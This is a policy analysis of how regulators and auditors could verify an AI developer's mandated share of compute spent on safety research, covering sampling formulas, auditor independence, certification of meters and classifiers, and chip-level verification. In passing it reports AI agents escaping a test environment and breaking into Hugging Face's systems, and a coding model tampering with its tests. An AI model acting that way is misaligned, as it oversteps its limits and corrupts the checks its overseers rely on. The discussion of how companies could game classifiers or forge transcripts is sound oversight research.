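| Safety researchers | 40 (10%) | 75 (15%) |
| Publications | 40 | 30 |
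| Safety publications | 10 (25%) | 15 (50%) |
| Grants to outside safety researchers | $5 million | $10 million |

The company has done nothing dishonest. It hired more safety researchers and gave away more money. It also stopped publishing most of its capability research, which doubled safety's share of its publications. Its research compute quadrupled, but most of the new chips went to capability work. Between the first year and the second, compute per safety researcher fell from 2.5 units to about 2.1, while other researchers went from 2.5 units each to about 9.

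Tadepalli takes a model from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Applied separately to safety and capability research, the model roughly estimates that safety progress rises by about 75 percent and capability progress by about 110 percent. The model describes software progress in general, and safety research may depend less on compute. Even so, a reader who followed only the proxies would probably expect safety to be gaining on capabilities.

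The proxies can also be wrong in the other direction. If the same company had raised safety's share of its compute but moved its safety posts to another website, its publication share would have fallen. This can't be ruled out at Anthropic, because nobody has published a series of its compute shares to compare with the decline in its safety publications.

A regulator can still use proxies to decide which self-reports need an explanation. Suppose a developer reports that 25 percent of its research compute goes to safety, but only 3 in 100 of its researchers work on safety. Those researchers would have to use, on average, about eleven times as much compute as their colleagues outside safety. That is possible if they run large experiments or rely heavily on AI agents, and the job logs would show whether they do.

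## Auditors: access, sampling and licensing

Job logs stay inside the company, so an outsider can test a reported share only if the company grants access. The outsider is normally an auditor, who traces the reported figure back to individual jobs and states how confident she is in the result. She can inspect only a small part of the records, and the company she is checking usually pays her.

### From the ledger to an opinion

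Suppose a developer must devote at least 25 percent of its compute to safety research, and it reports exactly 25 percent for a quarter. The auditor and the company first agree in writing what counts towards its total compute, including affiliates, rented chips and donated compute. The total comes to 40 million accelerator-hours, which the auditor reconciles with suppliers' invoices before she looks at any job, because a sample drawn from the company's ledger can't reveal a data centre that the ledger omits.

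The auditor should then draw a sample of jobs herself, after the quarter ends, so that the company can't prepare the jobs she will see. For each job, she reads the code, looks at the data and outputs, and compares them with the project description the company filed in advance. She can also have the company rerun part of a job to check whether it matches the log.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of AI companies' safety and security, recommends that auditors write down their questions and criteria before they know the results. For a mandated share, auditors would decide whether human-feedback training counts toward the share before finding out whether the company needs it to reach the required minimum.

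Interviews help when a job's purpose is unclear from the files. The auditor can meet the researcher who submitted the job, without a manager present, and ask what result would have counted as success. She should also talk to the people who run the scheduler, since they know which teams complain about a lack of chips and whether anyone changes project codes after a job finishes.

An auditor's opinion might read: "Safety research used an estimated 24 percent of the available accelerator-hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 22 to 26 percent. The company withheld the records of one project, so we counted that project as not qualifying." The second sentence follows a rule that Brundage and colleagues take from financial auditing, which is that auditors should draw adverse inferences if a company refuses access without adequate justification.

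An interval of 22 to 26 percent includes the 25 percent floor, so the law has to specify whether such a result counts as compliance. If a developer complies only when the whole interval lies above 25 percent, it needs an estimate of about 27 percent. If the regulator can penalise it only when the whole interval lies below 25 percent, a developer with a true share of 23 percent will avoid a penalty about half the time.

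### How many jobs to inspect

The number of draws depends on how precise the estimate has to be:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

The number of draws needed is n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e², where p is the expected share, e is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95 percent confidence. For a share near 25 percent and a margin of 2 points, n is 3.84 × 0.1875 / 0.0004, or about 1,800. A margin of 1 point would take about 7,200 draws. The size of the ledger hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

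The formula works for a mandated share only if the auditor draws accelerator-hours at random and inspects the job that used each one. A job that used 3,000 accelerator-hours is therefore 3,000 times as likely to be drawn as a job that used one. If the rule weights hours by chip speed, the draw has to use the same weights. An idle hour counts as not qualifying and takes no time to inspect.

Drawing jobs with equal probability can go badly wrong, because a few training runs may use most of the compute. Suppose the 40 million hours consist of these jobs:

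| | Jobs | Hours per job | Safety jobs | Safety hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small jobs | 9,990 | 1,000 | 3,996 | 4 million |
| Large training runs | 10 | 3 million | 2 | 6 million |
| Total | 10,000 | | 3,998 | 10 million |

The safety share is 25 percent of the hours, but 40 percent of the jobs are safety jobs, so counting jobs would overstate the share. Weighting each sampled job by its hours doesn't solve the problem, because a simple random sample of 1,800 jobs contains, on average, only 1.8 of the ten large runs. About one sample in seven contains none of them and gives an estimate of 40 percent. A sample with only one large run gives an estimate of 15 percent if that run is a capability run and 78 percent if it is a safety run.

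If the auditor samples hours, about 1,350 of her 1,800 draws fall on the ten large runs, and she needs to inspect each of those runs only once. The other 450 or so fall on small jobs, nearly all different. She can reduce the work further by inspecting all ten large runs and sampling only the small jobs. Because small jobs make up a quarter of the hours, a margin of error of 8 percentage points on their safety share becomes 2 points on the overall share, and about 145 draws are enough to achieve that.

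The auditor can also save work by using the developer's own labels. A company under a safety floor has little reason to label safety research as something else, so the auditor can sample only the 10 million hours it claims as safety research. Financial auditors do much the same when they sample a company's assets by value to look for overstatement. To estimate the overall share within 2 points, the auditor has to estimate the genuine fraction of the claimed hours within 8 points, which takes at most about 150 draws.

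Inspecting fewer jobs matters because inspection is slow. At two hours a job, 1,800 different jobs would take eight people a quarter, while 155 would take one person about two months. Automated classifiers might do a first pass.

No sample size corrects for misclassification, though. Suppose the true share is 20 percent, and the auditor wrongly accepts a tenth of the other hours as safety research and wrongly rejects a twentieth of the real safety hours. As her sample grows, her estimate will settle at 27 percent, well above the floor, with a narrower interval around the wrong number. A second auditor could independently classify some of the same jobs, and the opinion could report how often the two disagreed. This matters most for large runs, because each of the ten makes up 7.5 percent of the total. Reclassifying one safety run as capability research would cut the share from 25 to 17.5 percent.

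### How much access is enough

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how confident an auditor can be in her conclusions. They think an audit of a whole company must cover its computing hardware and how the company allocates it. They stress that their cost estimates are loose.

| Level | Duration | Evidence about compute | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Mainly the company's own statements | $300,000 to $600,000 |
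| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Compute allocation records, samples of training and testing logs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Detailed logs, full compute accounting, continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year |

An audit of a mandated share needs at least AAL-2, because the auditor can't sample jobs without allocation records and logs. But an AAL-2 audit assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor, and it can't detect undisclosed training runs. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take claims about compute use largely on trust. To rule out large hidden runs, auditors need the compute accounting of AAL-3, which systematically tracks computing power to verify that the company used it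 as described.

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible. It said AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 if companies and funders soon invested heavily in the methods. Suppliers' invoices and power readings give an auditor of a mandated share an advantage, because they are evidence about the total that the developer doesn't control. With them, an AAL-2 audit could probably support a useful opinion on the share, though it would still miss a carefully doctored log. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, since even several million dollars a year is tiny beside a frontier developer's compute bill.

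Companies have better reason to worry about secrecy, because the code for recent training runs is among their most valuable property. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

More of one resource can sometimes make up for less of another. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to audit AI models. They varied how much of a model's internal computation the auditing network received, how many queries it could make and how large the network was. Queries and size mattered more than access for estimating the average difference in a model's predictions for two groups of people. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped a model's real response for its response to another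 input. Access to a first internal layer was crucial for spotting lies by language models, while more queries and a larger network helped modestly.

These were simulated audits of models, so they apply to compute ledgers only by analogy. A mandated share is an average over many cases, which suggests that an auditor with unaltered records but limited access could compensate by taking a larger sample. If the company may have altered the records, a larger sample will help little. The auditor would need evidence that is harder to fake, such as the scheduler's raw logs, copied to a machine where the company can't edit them.

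Outside investigators have sometimes had much less access. After OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, according to Goyal and colleagues. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, couldn't query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report. In six eight-hour days, three people would have less than five minutes for each of 1,800 jobs. METR had far more access during its stay at Anthropic, but Anthropic granted it voluntarily.

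### Who may audit

Illinois is the first American state to require such checks. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, and its audit requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A company that later becomes a large frontier developer has 90 days before the requirement applies to it.

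Each year, the developer must hire an independent third party to assess whether it has substantially complied with the act and whether its internal controls work (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and give the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

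The audit appears to cover resource allocation only if the developer includes it in its safety framework. None of the duties that Cooley lists concerns how developers divide compute or money. According to *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the auditor checks whether the developer complies with its own published framework and doesn't judge whether the safeguards are adequate. The act, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks. A promise to spend 10 percent of research compute on safety could plausibly be one of those protocols, and the auditor would then have to check whether the developer kept it.

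California has passed a law regulating AI auditors but doesn't yet require frontier developers to hire one. AB 1405, which the governor approved on September 9, 2026, creates a public registry of auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). To register, auditors must list their certifications, describe their procedures and pay a fee, but they don't take an exam, and the state expressly declines to endorse them. They must also disclose any material gaps in evidence or access in their audit reports and keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. A regulator who doubted a reported share could use those documents to repeat the classification behind it.

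The other law, SB 813, gives the state until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), explicitly does not require developers to hire one or undergo an audit. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary.

Neither California law mentions compute or research spending. Both define a covered audit as one that examines the controls a company has "implemented for an AI system or model" and needs in order to comply with state law. If California enacted a safety floor, the controls behind a developer's compute ledger would be necessary for compliance. But the ledger covers the whole company, so a developer could argue that it did not implement the ledger "for an AI system or model". A legislator who wanted registered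 auditors to check a mandated share would be safer naming compute and spending records in the definition.

Further audit mandates may follow. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the California laws are a first step towards auditing requirements and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". The White House Accord also provides for an external auditor, but it is voluntary.

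### Who pays the auditor

Both California laws let the audited company pay its auditor. SB 813 allows payment at market rates as long as it doesn't depend on the result, and AB 1405 doesn't treat reasonable compensation as a conflict of interest by itself. Brundage and colleagues consider such rules necessary but insufficient. An auditor with a fixed fee may still fear losing next year's contract if she gives an unfavourable opinion, and allowing companies to choose their auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

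A mandated share is particularly exposed to this pressure because many jobs serve both safety and capability. Suppose a developer reports a safety share of 25 percent, but a fifth of the hours it claims as safety research could reasonably be classified either way. The share could then be anywhere from 20 to 25 percent, depending on how the auditor classifies those hours. She could resolve every doubtful case in her client's favour without recording anything false.

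Limiting an auditor's dependence on any one client is harder in AI than in other fields. Financial auditing rules typically treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. But a firm that audited five frontier developers for equal fees, and had no other clients, would get 20 percent of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors may need clients outside the field.

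They want progress by the end of 2026 in research on other ways to pay auditors, and at AAL-3 they would require the money to come from someone other than the audited company. A regulator could, for example, charge every developer a levy and assign the auditors itself. According to Cooley, the Illinois act requires large developers to pay assessments towards the cost of administering it, so the state could collect such a levy through those assessments. But under the current act, each developer hires its own auditor.

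Experts who move between developers and auditors pose a related problem. AB 1405 bars a firm from assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company on the subject of the audit. It also forbids individual auditors to seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft also barred them from accepting such a job for 12 months afterward, but the enacted text doesn't, so an auditor could approve a developer's safety share in March and join its staff in April. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions but, because experts are scarce, would still let recent employees of AI companies work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks.

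They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. For a mandated share, such a body could sample a hundred jobs from a finished audit and classify them again. If it classified markedly fewer as safety research than the auditor had, it could reopen the audit or revoke the auditor's credentials.

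### Whistleblowers in place of auditors

The AI Futures Project tentatively suggests that, with harsh enough penalties, interviews with whistleblowers and legal protection for them might suffice to verify that a company allocates enough compute to meet the floor for external inference. It would still prefer auditors with extensive internal access.

The idea is most plausible for external inference. If a company required to use at least 70 percent of its chips to serve customers used only 50 percent, the staff who plan capacity and run the scheduler would know. If 30 people know and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 45 percent. If the company limits the knowledge to five people, the chance falls to about 10 percent.

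The less likely cheating is to be detected, the larger the penalty must be to deter it. If cheating is worth $500 million to a company, the fine must exceed about $1.1 billion when the chance of exposure is 45 percent, and $5 billion when it is 10 percent. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is far below both. Very large fines may discourage whistleblowers, since employees who own shares in the company would lose money by reporting it. Brundage and colleagues suggest bounties for whistleblowers, which could offset that loss.

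Existing whistleblower protections differ between states. California lets covered employees sue over retaliation and recover their attorney's fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Illinois act adds whistleblower reporting duties inside companies, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes, but only the attorney general can enforce it.

Whistleblowers are less useful for a safety floor. A researcher may know that managers relabelled her own project, but she can't tell whether the whole company is at 23 or 27 percent, and her colleagues may sincerely disagree with her about the label. OpenAI's 2023 pledge is the closest test case. Kahn's sources spoke only after OpenAI had disbanded the Superalignment team, and they gave no figure for the compute it had received. A law with protections and penalties might have brought them forward sooner,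 but they would still have lacked that figure.

Tips could still help an auditor choose which jobs to open or which building to visit. She should keep the jobs she inspects because of a tip separate from her random sample, since adding suspicious jobs to it would bias the estimate downwards.

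## Certified assessment tools and what certification guarantees

An auditor who inspects jobs one at a time could use software for part of the work. A compute meter would count the accelerator-hours or FLOP that each job used, and a job classifier would separate safety research from everything else. A regulator would want such tools certified, meaning that an accredited body has tested them against a published standard. Electricity meters, where one party also gains from a wrong reading, have been certified this way for decades.

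### How an electricity meter gets its certificate

Legal metrology is the law of measuring instruments used in trade and regulation. The International Organisation of Legal Metrology (OIML), an intergovernmental treaty body, writes model rules that its member states can adopt.

The first step is type approval, in which a laboratory tests examples of a new design. The European Union's *Directive 2014/32/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), in its text as of the end of 2020, requires an instrument's error to stay within a "maximum permissible error" under stated operating conditions. If the limit were 2 percent, a meter measuring 1,000 kilowatt-hours would have to show between 980 and 1,020. The laboratory also varies what the directive calls influence quantities, such as temperature and voltage, which the meter isn't measuring but could affect its reading.

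Initial verification then checks that each newly built meter performs like the approved type. Manufacturers may do this themselves if the authorities trust their quality control, and OIML has published criteria for authorising them. Sealing protects the meter afterwards. Under the directive, manufacturers must make critical components securable, any intervention must leave evidence, and it must be impossible to reset a utility meter's running total during use.

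Certificates can also expire. The UK's *Meters (Certification) Regulations 1998* set a default period of ten years, after which the supplier must take the meter out of service. Tests of installed meters can lengthen or shorten that period for a whole type, according to *Electricity meter certification*, guidance from Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS). OPSS's *In service testing handbook* explains that meters approved under the European rules have no fixed expiry date and may stay in use as long as they conform. To check this, OPSS asks suppliers each year which models they have installed and selects samples for testing.

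Someone also has to check the certifier. OIML (2020) requires test laboratories to meet the international standard ISO/IEC 17025 and the authorities that issue its certificates to meet ISO/IEC 17065. Under the stricter of its two certification schemes, they must prove this through accreditation or peer assessment, while under the other they may declare it themselves with supporting evidence.

A valid certificate is therefore good evidence that a sealed meter reads within a known error under known conditions, but it doesn't rule out that the customer has run a cable around the meter.

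### The same steps for compute and research jobs

Each step has a plausible equivalent for the two tools:

| Step | Compute meter | Job classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Type approval | A laboratory runs jobs that need a known amount of arithmetic | A laboratory runs the classifier on jobs that experts have already labelled |
| Initial verification | An inspector repeats a reference job in each data centre | An inspector confirms that the company installed the approved version and that every job passes through it |
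| Sealing | The chip runs only signed software and records any change | The regulator keeps a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the classifier |
| Recalibration | The inspector repeats the reference job when chips or software change | Experts label a fresh sample of jobs each quarter |
| Accreditation | An outside body checks the laboratory's competence in measurement | It also checks whether the laboratory's experts understand AI research |

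The compute meter is much closer to an electricity meter because it can be tested against a known quantity. Multiplying two square matrices with 10,000 rows and columns takes about 2 × 10,000³, or 2 × 10¹², FLOP. If the meter shows 1.9 × 10¹², it reads 5 percent low, and any laboratory can repeat the test.

A laboratory can only test a classifier of safety research by comparing its output with the judgement of experts, because there is no physical reference to measure it against. Experts disagree about what safety research includes. If two panels label 10 percent of the test jobs differently, a classifier that matches one panel perfectly will have a 10 percent error rate when measured against the other. The certificate would therefore have to state which definition of safety research the experts applied, and the classifier would need new tests under any other definition.

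The wording of a job's description is also an influence quantity. The laboratory could test for it by having people reword descriptions of the same jobs and checking whether the labels change. But a company can change many things at once and keep whichever version passes. The directive's tests normally vary each influence separately, and an influence such as the weather doesn't change in response to the meter's readings.

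### The tools that exist

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have certified a compute meter or job classifier for checking how an AI developer divides its resources. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) assessed 20 mechanisms and listed on-chip FLOP metering among those that still need research and development.

None of the best-known standards work on AI is known to include a method for measuring a company's safety share, although a less prominent draft may do so. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI activities. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that Anthropic holds a certificate whose scope includes the research and development behind its Claude services. But the statement of applicability, which specifies the controls the company applies, isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether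 any of them covers compute accounts. The US standards agency NIST has a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the EU AI Act.

Tools that assess AI systems are common, but they measure properties of the systems themselves. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) gives standardised assessment tools their own layer and says they are generally code libraries that test requirements such as fairness. Other tools, available online, tell companies whether they comply with the EU AI Act. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examined 12 of these and found them useful for orientation but unreliable as compliance mechanisms. Many oversimplified the law and gave hedged answers that were hard to act on. The study warns that a poor tool can give developers false confidence. A certificate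 that covered only the tool's software, and not its answers, would make that worse.

### The accounting standard a meter would need

A laboratory can't certify a compute meter until someone has specified what the meter should count. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) identified the lack of such a standard when few laws mentioned compute. Developers sometimes reported the compute behind a research paper, but they used different methods, mixed several kinds of chip and numerical precision, and often started from models someone else had trained. Without a standard, even an honest developer couldn't report a figure that others could compare with their own.

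Brundage and colleagues proposed only that one or more AI developers account for the compute of a single project in great detail and report whether others could adopt the method. They weren't sure that standardisation was viable, and they did not want to require comprehensive reports from everyone. An auditor with such an account of one project might notice that an organisation had more compute than it had reported using on that project, and ask about the rest.

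No developer seems to have published a pilot in that form. The rules that followed came instead from laws that apply only to models above a compute or cost threshold, because companies needed to know whether their models crossed it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) identifies only two open sets of guidelines, a 2024 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and the European Commission's draft for the EU AI Act. Both allowed reasonable estimates, but they differed over what to count. The Commission included the compute used to curate data and to train a "teacher" model whose outputs then train a smaller one. The industry brief left out the teacher, so a developer could report the small amount of compute used to train the final model and omit the larger amount used to train its teacher.

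Casper and colleagues wanted to count everything upstream of the finished system, including abandoned branches and repeated computations. This choice would matter a great deal for a mandated share. A developer might use 60 units of compute on a teacher model and abandoned runs, 30 on the final training run and 10 on safety research. The safety share is 10 percent if the standard counts the first 60 units, but 25 percent (10 out of 40) if it leaves them out.

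They would also let developers exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, so that a threshold doesn't discourage it. To claim the exclusion, a developer would have to explain why each activity doesn't also improve capability, in a form an auditor could check. Developers would gain by calling work safety research under either this exclusion or a safety floor, so the itemised report could serve both rules with little change.

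These guidelines cover the compute used for particular models, but checking a mandated share requires accounts for the whole company. Gan concludes that developers do not yet keep the accounts an audit would need. Casper and colleagues also recommend revising the standards as often as every three or six months, so a certified compute meter might need new approval many times in the ten years that an electricity meter's certificate lasts.

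### What a classifier's errors do to the share

Suppose a regulator approves a job classifier with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, measured by accelerator-hours. The classifier correctly identifies 90 percent of the hours spent on safety research and wrongly counts 5 percent of all other hours as safety research. If a developer uses 100 million accelerator-hours in a quarter, 10 million of them for safety research, the classifier counts 9 million of those hours plus 4.5 million of the other 90 million. The measured share is 13.5 percent, so the developer passes a 12 percent floor with a true share of 10 percent.

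In general:

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the formula gives (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.085 / 0.85, or 10 percent. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The reading is too high because safety research is a small part of the total, so wrongly counting even a small fraction of the other work adds more hours than the classifier misses. A developer with no safety research would get a reading of 5 percent, and one with a true share of 8.2 percent would just reach the 12 percent floor. The errors cancel at a true share of one third. Above that, the reading is too low and an honest developer could fail.

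The correction depends on accurate values for both error rates, but specificity matters more. If the real specificity is 93 percent but the certificate lists 95, the classifier reads 15.3 percent and the corrected share is 12.1 percent, so the developer passes again. An equal error in the sensitivity would change the result by only about a quarter of a point. To measure a specificity of about 95 percent to within 1 point, experts would have to inspect roughly 1,800 randomly drawn accelerator-hours of non-safety work. An auditor needs about as many draws to estimate a 25 percent share to within 2 points without any classifier, so the classifier saves labour only if one set of tests remains valid for many companies or quarters.

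The laboratory should sample test cases in proportion to their accelerator-hours, as an auditor would. Wrongly accepting a single capability run of 3 million hours adds 3 percentage points to this developer's share, even if every other label is correct.

The certificate should therefore include the uncertainty as well as the error rates. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) proposes a signed, dated and machine-readable certificate for compliance scores, modelled on those for calibrated instruments. It would record the method, the score, its 95 percent interval and how long the result remains valid. In the worked example, a system passes if its whole interval clears the threshold, and the case goes to further review if the threshold falls inside the interval. A margin of 1 point on specificity alone gives the corrected 10 percent an interval of roughly 9 to 11 percent.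 The developer would fail a 12 percent floor, while a 10.5 percent floor would send the case to an auditor.

### When companies write for the classifier

The certified error rates were measured on job descriptions written before anything depended on them. Once a company has to meet a minimum share, it can run draft descriptions through the tool and keep the wording that passes. For example, it might change "Improve the coding model's test results" to "Stop the coding model from tampering with tests", and both could be accurate descriptions of the same job.

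Suppose the new wording lowers the specificity from 95 to 90 percent, but the regulator still uses 95 in the correction. A developer with a true share of 10 percent now gets a raw reading of 18 percent, which the formula corrects to 15.3 percent. It could cut its safety research to 6.5 percent of compute and still get a corrected reading of 12 percent. Nobody has altered the classifier, so the seal is intact, and the certificate has not expired. Casper and colleagues quote a general form of the problem from the economist Jón Danielsson, who wrote that "Any statistical relationship will break down when used for policy purposes."

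A regulator could respond by remeasuring the error rates each quarter on randomly drawn jobs that auditors inspect by hand. This would restore the correction but lose much of the saving in labour. The regulator could instead publish the definition, the test procedure and the permitted error, but keep the test jobs secret. It could also withhold the classifier so that companies couldn't practise on it, though they would still learn something from their quarterly results.

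A tool that reads code, data or physical signals should be harder to fool than one that reads descriptions. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip to identify what it was doing. They recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI computing with 97 percent accuracy on models that weren't in its training data. They then tried four ways a dishonest operator might disguise training as inference. A version of the detector trained to resist evasion, but not on the strategy being tested, caught at least 99 percent of the training in three of the four cases.

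A certifier should require this kind of test, but this one covered only one chip in a laboratory. Power signals can also cause the opposite error. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found loads that every classifier it tried mistook for training. Neither study tries to separate safety training from capability training.

### Evidence from the chips

A chip could also record part of what it computes. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a system for checking whether anyone has used large numbers of AI chips for a training run that breaks agreed rules.

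Software built into each chip would pause the work at random moments and copy the part of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) held in that chip's memory. The developer would keep the copy, and the chip would store only the copy's hash or send that hash to a server the verifier trusts. If the developer later substituted other weights, their hash wouldn't match the recorded one.

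The developer also keeps a transcript of each training run, containing the data in order, the settings, and checkpoints of the whole model. To check a transcript, the verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the training between them with the declared data. The result should come close to the later checkpoint, though small numerical differences between machines prevent an exact match. The verifier also confirms that the run would have produced the weights whose hash the chip recorded. These checks would run on a separate cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so the verifier never has to see the raw data.

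Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips to check the serial numbers, the stored hashes and any signs of tampering. If a fraction q of the chips holds evidence of a forbidden run, the number of inspections needed to find at least one with probability p is

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

In one of Shavit's examples, a developer with 100,000 chips uses 314 of them for a year on a run of about 10^25 FLOP. Each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, and the verifier wants to catch the run within 30 days of its end. About 95 percent of the 314 chips would have saved a snapshot in any 30 days, so q, the share of all the developer's chips that would have saved a snapshot of the run in that time, is about 0.3 percent. The verifier then needs 771 inspections a year for a 90 percent chance of detecting the run.

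To verify a mandated share, the verifier has to estimate a proportion, so finding one chip that violated the rules isn't enough. Snapshots taken at random moments on random chips suit this purpose because they are close to a random sample of accelerator-hours. At Shavit's rate, 50,000 chips would save about 455,000 snapshots in a 91-day quarter. An auditor could draw 1,800 of them and ask the developer to match each one to a job in its ledger. If the ledger assigned a chip to an interpretability experiment but the snapshot came from a large pretraining run, the entry would be false.

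Shavit calls the design high-level and leaves several problems open. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. The system isn't meant for small training runs, which may make up much of a company's safety research. Inference would need a separate, similar check. Researchers have found ways to forge transcripts that pass the earlier replay tests. One defence is to make developers commit to the training data before a run starts, but in reinforcement learning the model generates much of its data during the run.

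### What researchers have built since

Later work has developed parts of this design. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides training and inference into blocks and records a hash for each. A customer can recompute selected blocks inside protected hardware and compare the results. The method tolerates ordinary rounding differences and runs on standard equipment. *OVIG* (2026) checks training by comparing gradients, which determine how the weights change, and reduces the work by examining only some of the evidence.

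Cryptographic proofs could offer a stronger guarantee that a computation followed the declared steps, but *OVIG* describes them as still costly and hard to deploy at scale for the routine training of large models. A valid proof also doesn't guarantee that the computation was as large as the model's declared size implies. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a provider can choose the weights of a nominally large model so that its computation reduces to that of a much smaller one, and the proof will still be valid. A developer whose safety share was based on the declared size of its models could therefore claim compute that it never used. A meter that counted the hours each chip was used would expose the difference.

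*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes compute accounting, which tests whether the declared jobs add up to the verifier's own estimate of the total compute a cluster used. Even physical sensors offer no simple way to deduce how fast a chip is computing, so one option is to count active chip-hours instead. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of the data that enters and leaves a cluster, as raw evidence for later checks. It does not cover undeclared chips.

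If these methods matured, they could show in considerable detail what ran on a declared chip. Shavit's verifier could learn how much compute a run took, whether its data contained code for cyberattacks, and how much of the training used reinforcement learning. But he notes that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Safety and capability research can overlap even in code and data. For the coding model that altered its tests, a replay could confirm that 512 chips retrained it for 60 hours on the declared examples, but not whether the company wanted a more honest model or a more useful one.

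## What spending-share laws in other fields have shown

No tool can settle why a company ran a job, so a great deal depends on how companies behave once a share is binding. No AI developer has been in that position yet. Companies and public agencies in other fields have, and economists and government auditors have studied what they did. Four laws are close enough to a mandated safety share to be useful:

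| Law | Share | Who calculates it | If the share is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's InnoCom programme | R&D worth 3 to 6 percent of sales | The company, with a special audit | The company pays the normal tax rate |
| US medical loss ratio | 80 or 85 percent of premiums on medical claims and better care | The insurer | The insurer owes its customers the difference |
| India's Companies Act, Section 135, as enacted in 2013 | 2 percent of profit on social causes | The company's board | The company explains itself or pays a small fine |
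| US small-business research programme | 2.5 percent of outside research budgets, until 2011 | Each federal agency | Congress hears about it |

The Chinese programme is a reward, so a company content with the normal tax rate can ignore it. The other three are obligations.

Each law ran into a different problem. American agencies miscalculated the total on which their share was based, Chinese companies relabelled other expenses as R&D, Indian companies that had been spending more than the minimum cut back, and American insurers' costs rose. Miscalculation and relabelling would probably occur among AI developers in much the same way. Whether developers cut back would depend on where legislators set the minimum, and the insurers' problem would apply only in part.

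### Agencies that got the total wrong

The US Small Business Innovation Research programme required every federal agency that spent at least $100 million a year on outside research to give small businesses a minimum percentage of that money. A smaller companion programme required agencies that spent at least $1 billion to set aside another 0.3 percent. Each agency calculated its own total and explained its method to the Small Business Administration, which reported to Congress.

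GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2013), a review by Congress's auditors, found that eight of the 11 agencies didn't consistently spend the required minimum in fiscal years 2006 to 2011. Over the six years, they fell short by a total of only $80 million out of $13.1 billion, or 0.6 percent. But that figure relies on each agency's own calculation of its minimum, and some of those calculations were wrong.

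The Department of Transportation left the Federal Aviation Administration's research out of its total and gave GAO no legal basis for doing so. By its own figures, the department had to spend at least $43 million over the six years and spent $36 million, or 84 percent of the minimum. The exclusion lowered the minimum by $34.7 million. With that amount added back, the department spent 46 percent of the minimum.

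Agencies also made smaller errors. The Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services excluded some of their own units because each unit spent less than $1 billion, although the threshold applied to the whole department. When Congress passed the budget late, agencies improvised their calculations. One used its actual spending from the year before, while NASA took the previous year's ratio of outside research to all research and applied it to the current budget. The SBA's guidance didn't cover late budgets, so GAO found it hard to tell whether the calculations were correct.

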